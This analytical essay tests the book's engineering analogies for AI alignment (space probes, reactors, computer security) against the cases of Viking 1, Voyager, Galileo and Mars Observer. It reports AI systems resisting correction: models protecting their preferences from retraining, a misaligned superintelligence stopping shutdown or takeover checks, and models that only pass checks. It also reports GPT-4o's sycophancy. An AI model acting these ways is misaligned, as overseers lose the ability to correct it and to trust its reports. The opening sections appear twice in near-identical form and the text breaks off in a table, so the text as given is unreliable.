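# Space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security as analogies for AI alignment that cannot be corrected after failure

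## The argument and what an analogy must show

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book about the danger of superhuman artificial intelligence, published by Little, Brown and Company in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 under another name, and Soares is its president. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic AI risk, names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as two prominent researchers of the 2000s. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares trains large AI models for a living. As a lay reader points out in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, their background is in conceptual work on intelligence and decision theory. This is relevant because the book relies on comparisons with engineering.

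Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" (the book, quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They did not mean any system that existed when they wrote.

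Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, without causing a catastrophe. *A Cursed Problem*, part of the book's companion website, describes alignment for a superintelligence as the challenge of getting useful work out of the system safely. The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They set up billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts them until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA. Developers can test what the finished model does, but they can't tell from the weights what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to match the makers' wishes during training and differ from them elsewhere, much as evolution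 gave humans a taste for energy-rich sugar and humans then invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

### Before and after

Chapter 10 of the book, "A Cursed Problem", is about why AI misalignment is hard to fix. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's companion website, restates the chapter's central argument. The argument is that makers have to align an AI while it is still too weak to kill them, and their work must still hold once that AI, or a collection of AIs, is strong enough to kill everyone. Every experiment that people are certain to survive takes place in the earlier period. Giving an AI a real opportunity to take over would settle whether the alignment holds, but nobody would learn anything from that experiment if it went badly.

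Testing a weak AI may not show how a strong one would behave, because a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overthrow anybody, and it may behave well for that reason alone. In the argument's analogy, people try out a co-worker called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Engineers and statisticians call it a distribution shift when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained or tested.

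The argument addresses two proposed ways around this problem. In the first, researchers would learn to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do if it had a chance to take over. That prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work that nobody had tested on a superintelligence, and the AI's mind is liable to change as it grows or builds successors. In the second, researchers would trick an AI into believing it had the means to take over, and train it to hold back. But this would train an AI dull enough to fall for the trick, and a superintelligence that had built a real weapon and understood it in detail would be in a different position.

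Even a large amount of good evidence doesn't help if it all comes from one side of the gap. The argument's example is Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but would have ruined anyone who used it to plan a delivery at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that amount to a point of no return. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, written by someone who works on alignment, makes the case against this break more fully. It argues that a long series of AIs will start as interns, move up to junior and then senior jobs, and perhaps reach a post such as mayor of a real town. A catastrophe would come without warning only if each of them hid its intentions perfectly while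 still failing at many other tasks. A reply below the post accepts that the progression will be smooth but argues that the problem remains, because people can observe and learn from the early failures, whereas eventually "failure kills the observer", and somebody still has to generalise from the first kind of failure to the second.

I would put the disagreement in terms of distance, and another participant in the same discussion supplies the means.

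## The argument and what an analogy must show

In September 2025, Little, Brown and Company published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 under another name, and Soares is its president. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic AI risk, names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as two prominent researchers of the 2000s. The book relies on comparisons with engineering, but neither Yudkowsky nor Soares trains large AI models for a living. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, written by a lay reader, points out that their background is in conceptual work on intelligence and decision theory.

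The book's title summarizes its thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" (quoted from the book in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They were not referring to any system that existed when they wrote.

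Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, without causing a catastrophe. For a superintelligence, *A Cursed Problem*, part of the book's companion website, describes it as getting useful work out of the system safely. The difficulty starts with training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, so developers don't write the behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA. Developers can test what the finished model does, but they can't tell from the weights what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to match the makers' wishes during training and differ from them elsewhere, much as evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich sugar and humans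 later invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

### Before and after

Chapter 10 of the book, "A Cursed Problem", is about why AI alignment is so hard to get right. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the companion website, restates its central argument. Developers have to align an AI while it is still too weak to kill them, and their methods must keep working once that AI, or a collection of AIs, is strong enough to kill everyone. Every experiment that people can be sure of surviving has to take place in the earlier period. Giving an AI a real opportunity to take over would settle whether the methods work, but nobody would learn anything if it went badly.

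A weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence of how a strong AI would behave, because a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overthrow anybody, and it may behave well for that reason alone. One analogy is making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used a distribution shift.

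One proposed way around this is for researchers to learn to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do if it had the chance to take over. That prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work that nobody had tested on a superintelligence, and the AI's mind is liable to change as it grows or builds successors. Another proposal is to trick an AI into believing it has the means to take over, and train it to hold back. But the AI trained this way would be one dull enough to be fooled, and a superintelligence that had built a real weapon and understood it in detail would be in a different position.

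Even a lot of good evidence doesn't help if it all comes from one side of the gap. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions, the authors note, but relying on it to plan a delivery at close to the speed of light would have been disastrous. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that amount to a point of no return. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, takes this doubt much further. It predicts a long series of AIs that start as interns, move up to junior and then senior jobs, and perhaps include the mayor of a real town. For the catastrophe to come without warning, each would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still bungling many other tasks. A commenter on the post accepts that the progression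 will be smooth but denies that this matters, because people would still have to generalise from failures they can observe and learn from to cases where "failure kills the observer".

Another participant in that discussion offers a more useful framing. Suppose that AIs with hostile aims can reliably hide them above some level of capability X, and that takeover becomes possible only at a higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study such AIs only below X, and what they learn has to hold up to Y, even if capability rises gradually. If hiding is harder than taking over, the critics are right and the failures will show up first. Gradual progress therefore still leaves a gap, though it may be much narrower than the jump from a town to a country, and the before-and-after argument doesn't establish how wide it is.

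### Curses and precedents

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) spells out a fairly exact meaning for the "curse" in the chapter's title. A curse is a property of a project that makes failure more likely or harder to undo, and that engineers can counteract but never remove. The model is an aircraft's weight, which is still there when wings hold the aircraft up and brings it down if they stop working. Similarly, engineers gave the Viking 1 Mars lander a radio link for software updates, but the lander was still out of reach, as they found when a faulty update broke the link.

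Yudkowsky names several curses. Inaccessibility means that nobody can reach the machine to repair it. Novelty means that the project meets conditions no earlier project met, as the Mars Observer probe did before it stopped transmitting on its way to Mars. Rapidity means that events happen too fast for the people who should respond to them. Ruin means that a bad enough failure rules out another attempt, which makes the problem a one-shot problem.

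The book uses three fields of engineering as precedents for alignment. The space probe stands for a machine that nobody can reach once it is in use, in conditions that no test on the ground fully reproduced. The nuclear reactor stands for a process that can amplify itself faster than its operators react, with a narrow margin between dying out and growing out of control. Computer security stands for a defence that must hold even in every rare situation its designers did not plan for, because an intelligent adversary is searching for one where it fails.

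Each of these analogies combines several comparisons, and the reactor analogy combines the most. *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the arguments on both sides, lists four curses for the reactor alone: speed, a narrow margin for error, self-amplification and complication. A reactor could resemble AI in its speed but not at all in its margin for error, so a single verdict on "the reactor analogy" would be of little use.

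### When an analogy carries weight

Paul Bartha describes the general form of such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Two domains are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has that feature too. Here the first domain is a branch of engineering, the second is the alignment of a superintelligence, and the further feature is being very hard to get right.

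Counting resemblances is not a sound way to judge an argument from analogy. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they had inhabitants. Bartha also recounts a joke of Peter Achinstein's. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical form as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour are commonly found in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments are.

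Bartha's own test has two parts. In the first domain, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature, either by helping to explain it or at least by reliably occurring with it. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the second domain, and no known difference that would break it.

One of his legal examples is a 1932 case in which the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care, the court argued, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents first. Courts later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift looks far more like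 a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but that resemblance was irrelevant to the reason for the rule.

A point of difference is a property that the precedent has and AI lacks, or the reverse, and that affects the conclusion. Many differences do not affect it. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "yes" and grant that some of the differences make alignment easier than engineering a nuclear power plant. This does not weaken their argument unless someone shows that one of those differences affects the cause of the difficulty.

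Bartha's test asks what caused the difficulty in each precedent and whether AI has the same cause. These engineering fields have also had many successes. Probes have reached other planets and most reactors have never exploded, because of radio links, control rods and a great deal of care. So one must also ask whether the remedy that worked in a field is available for AI. If AI has the cause and an equally good remedy, the precedent is a reason for hard work and some optimism. If it has the cause but no remedy, alignment is in a worse position than that field. If AI lacks the cause, the precedent does not apply.

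Even a good analogy usually needs to be followed by a test. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, and asked for an experiment to check. If the before-and-after argument is right, nobody can safely test a conclusion about superintelligence that way, so we have to rely on the analogies more than we normally would, and they are poorly suited to that. Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, calls arguments by analogy much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and observes that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better.

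### Final failure and likely failure

"Humanity gets only one try" and "the try will fail" are different claims, though debates about the book often treat them as the same. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5, that chance is 50% with one attempt and 97% with five. If p is 0.99, a single attempt has a 99% chance of success. Having only one try removes the benefit of repetition, including the chance to learn from a failure and raise p, but it does not determine p.

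A problem can have high stakes and still allow more than one attempt. An asteroid on course for Earth could kill everybody, but if a mission to deflect it fails with years to spare, engineers can send another. A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* defines a critical try as one where the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence fits this definition because a hostile one could stop people from building a replacement.

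Yudkowsky's own illustration of finality is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France learned from that war and prepared at great expense, but fell in 1940 when the German army came through the Ardennes forest. France could have survived many smaller mistakes, but it had no second try at the war as a whole. In most wars, though, one side wins on its only try, and another commenter pointed out that the German plan was also one-shot and worked.

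Yudkowsky does not claim that people can learn nothing from earlier, weaker AIs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had complained that he often slides from "you must get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything beforehand", and Yudkowsky's essay disowns the second statement. Defenders in the comments say the question was always whether people will learn enough. A sceptic there replies, fairly, that nothing in the essay could settle how much they will learn. Yudkowsky does claim that NASA engineers understood the conditions in space far better than AI developers understand what goes on inside their models, and that the change from a test chamber to space is smaller than the change from a laboratory AI to a superintelligence. He needs both claims to argue that failure is likely, as well as impossible to correct.

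The precedents do not equally support the two claims that failure is likely and that it cannot be corrected. Distance makes a probe's failure final for that mission, but it is little evidence of how often probes fail. Novel conditions, thin margins and a determined adversary all make failure more likely, but in fields where people have generally survived failures and been able to try again. Soviet engineers, for example, modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors after the 1986 accident. Speed supports both claims, because a fault that develops faster than operators can respond is harder to prevent from causing a failure and cannot be corrected in time.

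## Repairing a machine that is out of reach

Once a probe has left for another planet, its makers can change it only by radio. The radio link is a correction channel, a way for people to repair faults in a system already in use. It needs a transmitter on Earth, an antenna and receiver on board, a computer that can act on new instructions, and a team that knows what to send. If any of these fails and has no substitute, the makers can no longer repair the probe.

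### What engineers can and can't fix by radio

The basic tool is the command, a short coded message that makes the probe do something, such as turn off a heater or start transmitting at a certain hour. A software update, sent over the same radio link, changes what is stored in the memory of an onboard computer. Both take longer to reach a more distant probe. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, has travelled farther than any other spacecraft. According to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission, radio waves take 24 hours to reach it as of 18 November 2026. An engineer who sends an instruction learns two days later whether it worked.

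A probe therefore has to get through the start of an emergency without help. Designers give it spare parts and program its computers to detect faults and switch to the spares. The computers can also put the craft in a stable state and stop normal work until people on Earth can diagnose the problem. Engineers call this automatic response fault protection, and the stable state a safe mode or safe configuration. In October 2026 NASA listened for Voyager 1 twice, a day apart, and heard nothing. The signal came back a day later, before anyone had sent a command to fix it. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backup group had come on automatically. At the end of the month they still didn't know why the signal had disappeared.

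Commands from Earth cannot fix some spacecraft faults. JPL's *Viking Lander 2 Mission Concluded* explains that Viking Lander 2, the second of NASA's two landers on Mars in the late 1970s, stopped working in 1980 because its batteries had failed. Flight controllers spent weeks analysing its readings, but no command could restore the batteries. Commands also can't help a spacecraft that has exploded, which is the most likely reason Mars Observer went silent. Nor can engineers correct a fault that stops their commands from getting through, which is how they lost the other lander, Viking 1.

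### How an update ended the Viking 1 mission

Viking Lander 1 touched down on 20 July 1976 for a mission that NASA expected to last 90 days. Six years later it was still sending photographs and weather readings about once a week. The main source for what happened next is *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983), a JPL report that includes a day-by-day log.

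By January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Engineers tried to revive them by draining them deeply and recharging them, but within four months one battery had lost 80% of the capacity it had regained. In August a group of experts reviewed the problem and recommended, among other changes, draining the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. This required new instructions in the lander's computer. Sending instructions about the batteries was routine, and a ground station in Australia had done it on 5 September without trouble.

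The lander had lost some of its protection against mistakes. NASA had sent it to Mars with two receivers and two antennas. The high-gain antenna was sensitive but had to point at Earth, while the low-gain antenna could pick up a strong signal from a wide range of directions. One receiver had since failed, and the other was permanently wired to the high-gain antenna. Every command now had to come in through the high-gain antenna, which a stored program kept aimed at Earth using data that were good until 1994.

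On 19 November 1982 the Australian station sent the new charging instructions, but the lander did not reply as expected. On 20 November the project declared an emergency. Engineers first suspected a switch that cuts off equipment when the battery voltage drops too low, and on 23 November they sent commands to close it. Three days later they found the mistake. The new charging instructions had overwritten the antenna-pointing data in the lander's memory, so the lander was using battery settings to point its antenna. The antenna still moved on schedule, but it swept across Earth only by chance, on particular days.

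The engineers used an old simulation program to work out where the battery settings would make the antenna point, and then tried to contact the lander. A dish antenna picks up a little from outside its main beam, and they calculated that a signal sent at 80 kilowatts would arrive at 10 to 25 times the strength needed. JPL had retired the computers that once loaded commands automatically, so staff entered commands by hand, at two minutes each and no more than 24 at a time. On 9 December the team discovered that three batches of commands had been useless because somebody had left out a required string of 256 bits. New software in February 1983 allowed much longer transmissions, including one of 312 commands in a single session. Later that month the engineers told the lander to drive its antenna to the end of its travel, in case the antenna had stuck and its position no longer matched the computer's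 record, but they never heard from the lander again.

In January 1982 engineers had loaded a program that would switch on the transmitter after about eight weeks without a command from Earth. This was a sensible precaution against the failure of the last receiver, but the transmission would use the same antenna and pointing data. They listened for it in February 1983 and heard nothing. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), issued in April, announced that they would listen once more on 5 May.

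*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* tells this story briefly and gets the main point right, but two details are wrong. Yudkowsky dates the update to 11 November, eight days before the date in the JPL log. AmericaSpace's *First Successful Mars Landing Mission* (2015) gives 11 November as the end of the mission, and since the ground stations had a session booked for the 12th, the 11th may be the date of the last successful contact. Yudkowsky also writes that the antenna no longer pointed at "the orbiter", but NASA had switched off Viking Orbiter 1 in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth.

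These slips don't affect the argument, but one simplification does somewhat. In the essay, the bad update alone cuts off contact with the lander. The engineers thought their commands should still have been getting through, and they considered several other faults, including a computer that had shut down for lack of power. Nobody ever settled the question. The essay also leaves out the dead receiver. Mudgway's figures allow a rough estimate of what a working one could have done. In October 1982 the signal from Earth was over 400 times stronger than the lander needed with its high-gain antenna, and the low-gain antenna was about 48 times less sensitive. A receiver on the low-gain antenna would therefore have had roughly nine times the signal it required, wherever the high-gain antenna was pointing, and engineers could probably have sent the correct data again.

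So the update was fatal because the channel had already lost its backup and the team maintaining it had fewer people and worse tools than before. The loss of Viking 1 was more complicated than the essay suggests, but the fuller account is no more comforting. Correction channels wear out, and their owners may not notice how much they now depend on a single part.

NASA lost another probe, Mars Global Surveyor, in a similar way. In June 2006, while the probe was orbiting Mars, staff made a mistake in an update that set off a chain of events that drained the battery. Contact ended in November. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that NASA's review board found that the staff had followed standard procedures, and that the procedures weren't good enough to catch the error.

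### Repairs that worked

In November 2023 Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data, though engineers could tell that it was still receiving their commands. In March 2024 they traced the fault to the computer that packages data for transmission, where a single memory chip holding some of the software had failed. They couldn't repair the chip, and no single free space in the memory was big enough for the missing code. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how the team cut the code into sections, stored them in different places, changed them so that they still worked together, and corrected every reference to their old location. The team sent the first part on 18 April, and two days later received the first readable report on the spacecraft's condition in five months. By mid-June all four working instruments were returning data, according to SpaceNews.

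Like the operation that ended the Viking mission, this repair required engineers to write new contents into the memory of an old, distant computer. It worked partly because they were careful about what was stored where. They also had a great advantage over the Viking team, because the fault affected only what the probe sent, and it could still receive commands. They had plenty of time too, since a spacecraft coasting through interstellar space is in much the same condition after five months as it was before.

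Galileo, which NASA launched towards Jupiter in 1989, had a mechanical fault that software could not fix. Its main antenna was folded for launch, and JPL's *Galileo Antenna Deployment Problem Under Analysis* explains that a gear and levers were supposed to spread its ribs like those of an umbrella. In April 1991 it failed to open properly, leaving the probe with a small antenna. According to NASA, the main antenna would have sent over 100,000 bits per second from Jupiter and the small one only 10, so one second's worth of the planned data would take nearly three hours to send.

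Engineers tried into 1993 to free the stuck ribs by turning the craft to warm and cool the antenna and by pulsing its drive motors. When that failed, they used the small antenna instead. They wrote new software that let the probe compress its data before sending it, and changed how the radio signal carried the data. On the ground, they linked large dishes in Australia and California to pick up fainter signals. NASA expected these measures to save at least 70% of the original scientific goals and return an average of two or three pictures a day, according to its *Galileo Jupiter Arrival Press Kit* (1995).

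The engineers' plan for getting around the earlier fault made the mission depend more heavily on an onboard tape recorder, which would store the instruments' data as Galileo flew past a moon and play it back slowly over the following weeks. In October 1995, eight weeks before arrival, the recorder failed to stop rewinding. JPL's *Galileo on Track After Tape Recorder Recovery* describes the relief when tests showed that it still worked.

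Voyager 1 and Galileo could still receive commands, and their condition did not get much worse while engineers worked out a fix. The engineers could also use spare memory on Voyager 1 and a second antenna on Galileo. Viking 1 had none of these advantages by the end, because commands could reach it only through the damaged part and its batteries were failing.

Past successful repairs don't guarantee the next one. On 14 November 2026 Voyager 1 stopped sending science and engineering data again, as NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reported. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, writes that ground stations still picked up the probe's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data. At the start of December engineers had not found the cause. NASA pointed to a similar fault in 2023,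 which took about seven months to fix. Repairs also depend on the only NASA dish powerful enough to send commands to the Voyagers, and an upgrade took it out of service for most of the time between May 2025 and February 2026.

Yudkowsky concludes that a clever way of patching a probe is a shallow solution to a deep problem. He imagines a manager who boasts that a probe with software updates isn't inaccessible, and he thinks it would be crazy to give that manager even a 10% chance of landing one. The cases support him on the narrow point that the link can fail and leave the probe out of reach. They also show how much the shallow solution can achieve. Viking 1 lasted about 25 times as long as planned, and Voyager 1 has been flying for 49 years. A space agency can accept that record because it can survive losing a probe, but six good years followed by a fatal update, as with Viking 1, would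 not be a success if one failure would kill everyone.

### Correcting an AI model

Distance doesn't stop the developers of today's leading AI models from repairing them. Most people use such a model over the internet, and it runs in a data centre that its developer owns or rents. The developer has full access to the computers that store the model's weights, so it can train the model further, restore an earlier version, or stop offering the model.

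OpenAI reversed a bad update in April 2025. By the 25th it had finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that staff changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI had direct access to the model it was replacing, whereas the Viking engineers, who also tried to undo a bad update, had to reach their spacecraft through the antenna that the update had misdirected.

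Outsiders can also have a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were out of service for nearly three weeks, until Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

These are much better tools than a radio link, but they have limits. A rollback restores the earlier model but doesn't undo the effects of the faulty one, such as advice that users have already followed. Somebody also has to notice the fault. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but its measured results looked good and the company released it. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was easy to see. A fault that appeared only in rare or important situations could go unnoticed for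 far longer.

People can also make a model hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days because users objected so strongly. GPT-4o had no part in that decision, yet it was harder to retire than OpenAI had expected. A model that ran a hospital or a power grid would be even harder to retire.

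Some developers publish a model's weights, letting anyone download the file and run it on their own computers. The developer can later take down the page or release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies or make anyone install the correction. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it for purposes the developer tried to rule out. A leak has the same effect. In March 2023 somebody put the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

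In this respect a published model is less accessible than Voyager 1, which engineers can still command when the link works. The developer can't undo publication and gets only one chance to decide on it. But a bad release is not a one-shot problem for humanity as long as the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. People can study what went wrong and publish a better model next time, even though the bad one is still out there.

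### A machine that resists repair

A probe doesn't resist repair. Viking 1 was lost to human error and worn-out parts, but a working computer on board would have carried out any correct command it received. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to resist correction. Whatever it is trying to achieve, it would probably achieve less if people changed its goals or switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people. This is the main difference between a probe and the AI they have in mind, and it makes the AI harder to correct.

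The argument depends on the AI pursuing goals consistently, and on its developers having failed to train it to accept correction. Developers do try to do this. Experiments have found that some current models sometimes act to protect their existing preferences from retraining, and that retraining can leave unwanted behaviour in place while making it harder to detect. This is evidence that models can resist correction well before they reach superintelligence. It doesn't show that they usually resist or that they would succeed, and developers can still delete any model they host.

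A failed repair would also be harder to detect if the model resisted it. The Viking team knew within a day that something had gone wrong because an expected signal didn't arrive. A model that had only learned to pass its makers' checks would pass them even though the correction had failed. Its makers would then believe the correction had worked, and might rely on the model more heavily than before.

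The comparison fails Bartha's test on one point, because a probe is hard to repair due to its distance, and a hosted model isn't distant. Viking 1 is good evidence that a correction channel can fail, that an update can break it, and that competent people may not foresee this. But it is no evidence that an AI would try to close the channel. Yudkowsky and Soares need separate grounds for that claim, and the strength of the comparison depends on those grounds.

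Present hosted models are more like a machine kept in its manufacturer's workshop than a launched probe, because customers operate them from a distance and the developer can shut them down. For that to change, a model would have to run somewhere its developer couldn't reach, or be able to block or deceive the people who tried to alter it. A model could get out of reach if it copied its own weights to other computers, or if a thief copied them. A society that depended on a model too heavily to turn it off would be in a similar position, even if the model did nothing to prevent a shutdown.

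Engineers know in advance when a probe will launch and become unreachable, so they do their last checks before then. An AI might become uncorrectable gradually or without anyone noticing, and its developers might still be treating each update as reversible.

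## Tests on the ground and conditions in flight

Nobody can reach a probe after launch to repair it, so engineers try to find its faults beforehand. They shake it, heat and cool it in a vacuum chamber, and rehearse its commands on a copy of its computers. How useful these checks are depends on how closely conditions on the ground match those in flight. Yudkowsky's main example of a mismatch is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.

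### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992 to study the planet from orbit for one Martian year, or 687 days. On 21 August 1993, California time, the onboard computer began a stored sequence of commands to prepare the engines for braking into orbit. The engines burned monomethyl hydrazine with an oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide, which ignite when they touch. Small explosive charges would first open valves to let helium in and pressurise both tanks. Engineers worried that the shock might damage the radio's amplifier tubes, so they programmed the transmitter to switch off for ten minutes. The silence should have lasted 14 minutes, including the time the transmitter needed to warm up again, but the signal never came back.

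The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993), which NASA set up under Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory, had no wreckage and no readings from the moment of failure. The board listed about 60 things that could have gone wrong, then eliminated those that couldn't have silenced the craft within 14 minutes and kept it silent. It also set aside random breakdowns, because one was very unlikely to happen in just those 14 minutes after 11 months of flight. The most probable remaining cause was a burst pipe in the system that fed helium to the tanks.

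One helium supply served both tanks. Check valves, which are meant to let gas or liquid through in only one direction, separated the oxidiser tank from the helium pipes. In the board's reconstruction, a little oxidiser leaked back through these valves during the cruise and condensed in the coldest stretch of pipe. The first charge let helium into the oxidiser tank and pushed some of the leaked liquid into a side branch. Five minutes later, a second charge let helium flow towards the fuel tank, sweeping the oxidiser into a pipe wet with fuel. The two liquids burned, and the heat and pressure burst the pipe's thin titanium wall. Escaping helium would then have set the spacecraft spinning, probably too fast to keep its antenna pointed at Earth or its solar panels at the sun, while fuel sprayed over the wiring.

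Laboratory work after the loss showed that this was plausible but did not prove it. JPL tested identical check valves and found that one to two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through during the cruise even if the valves worked properly. The board's calculations suggested that a few tenths of a gram could be dangerous, though they assumed that the liquids mixed completely. An Air Force laboratory brought the liquids together 12 times in similar pipes. Ten attempts produced only slight warming, but another bulged a steel pipe so much that Mars Observer's weaker titanium pipe would probably have burst. The board still considered three other causes possible: a failed pressure regulator, a short circuit, and a valve's detonator flying loose and hitting another part. A separate review at JPL reached the same general conclusions, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer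 Identified*.

### Why nobody found the leak before launch

The check valves had flown before, but on satellites orbiting the Earth. The pipes on those satellites stay warm and helium flushes them regularly, so a slow leak doesn't matter much. On Mars Observer the valves had to hold back the oxidiser for 11 months in the cold. Engineers accepted them "by similarity", which means they relied on the design's earlier use instead of running new qualification tests. The test plan for the whole spacecraft included 300 hours in a vacuum chamber at extreme temperatures, but the cruise lasted about 8,000 hours.

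The original flight plan would have been much less demanding on the valves. *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, explains that NASA had intended to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, seven months before launch, managers postponed that step until the craft approached Mars. They were concerned that if the propellants leaked and reacted in the pipes during a long cruise, they could form salts that made the pressure regulator leak, as engineers had seen on the Viking missions. NASA had drawn a correct lesson from earlier spacecraft, but acting on it exposed the valves to a condition that nobody had checked them for.

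The board criticised the reuse of Earth-orbit hardware. The spacecraft's design came from military weather satellites, and NASA bought it at a fixed price as a slightly modified production model. After eight years of budget cuts, new requirements and a change of rocket, the modifications were no longer slight. Engineers had altered some systems so heavily that their good record was no longer much evidence that they would work. They had left other systems unchanged but never requalified them for a three-year mission to another planet. The board called this mistake the "heritage trap".

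Yudkowsky gets the main story right in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, and he presents it as a best guess. But he says the explosion happened when the engine restarted. The engine wasn't due to fire for another 68 hours, and the board traced the failure to pressurisation. He also says that both fuel and oxidiser leaked, whereas the board thought very little fuel had leaked. The board considered a burst pipe more likely than an explosion of the whole craft.

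His conclusion about testing has a bigger problem. He writes that no centrifuge or vacuum chamber would have faithfully reproduced 11 months of leaking in zero gravity. That's true, but once engineers had a reason to look for the leak, JPL found it in laboratory bench tests that ran in ordinary gravity for no more than about 300 hours. They could have run the same tests before launch. Mars Observer is therefore weak evidence that ground tests can't reveal what will happen in flight. It's better evidence that skilled people can test the wrong things because they don't know which of the many differences between ground and flight will matter. More thorough testing would have helped, as Yudkowsky's critics would expect, but NASA learned which test it had needed only after losing the spacecraft.

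### What repeated flights are worth

NASA could learn from the loss of Mars Observer and try again. In 1996 it launched Mars Global Surveyor with spare copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments, and that probe worked for ten years.

The overall record of Mars missions suggests how much experience can help. The table below judges each launch by its main spacecraft and counts it as a success only if that spacecraft did its main job. It leaves out missions still on their way.

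| Launched in | Missions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 |
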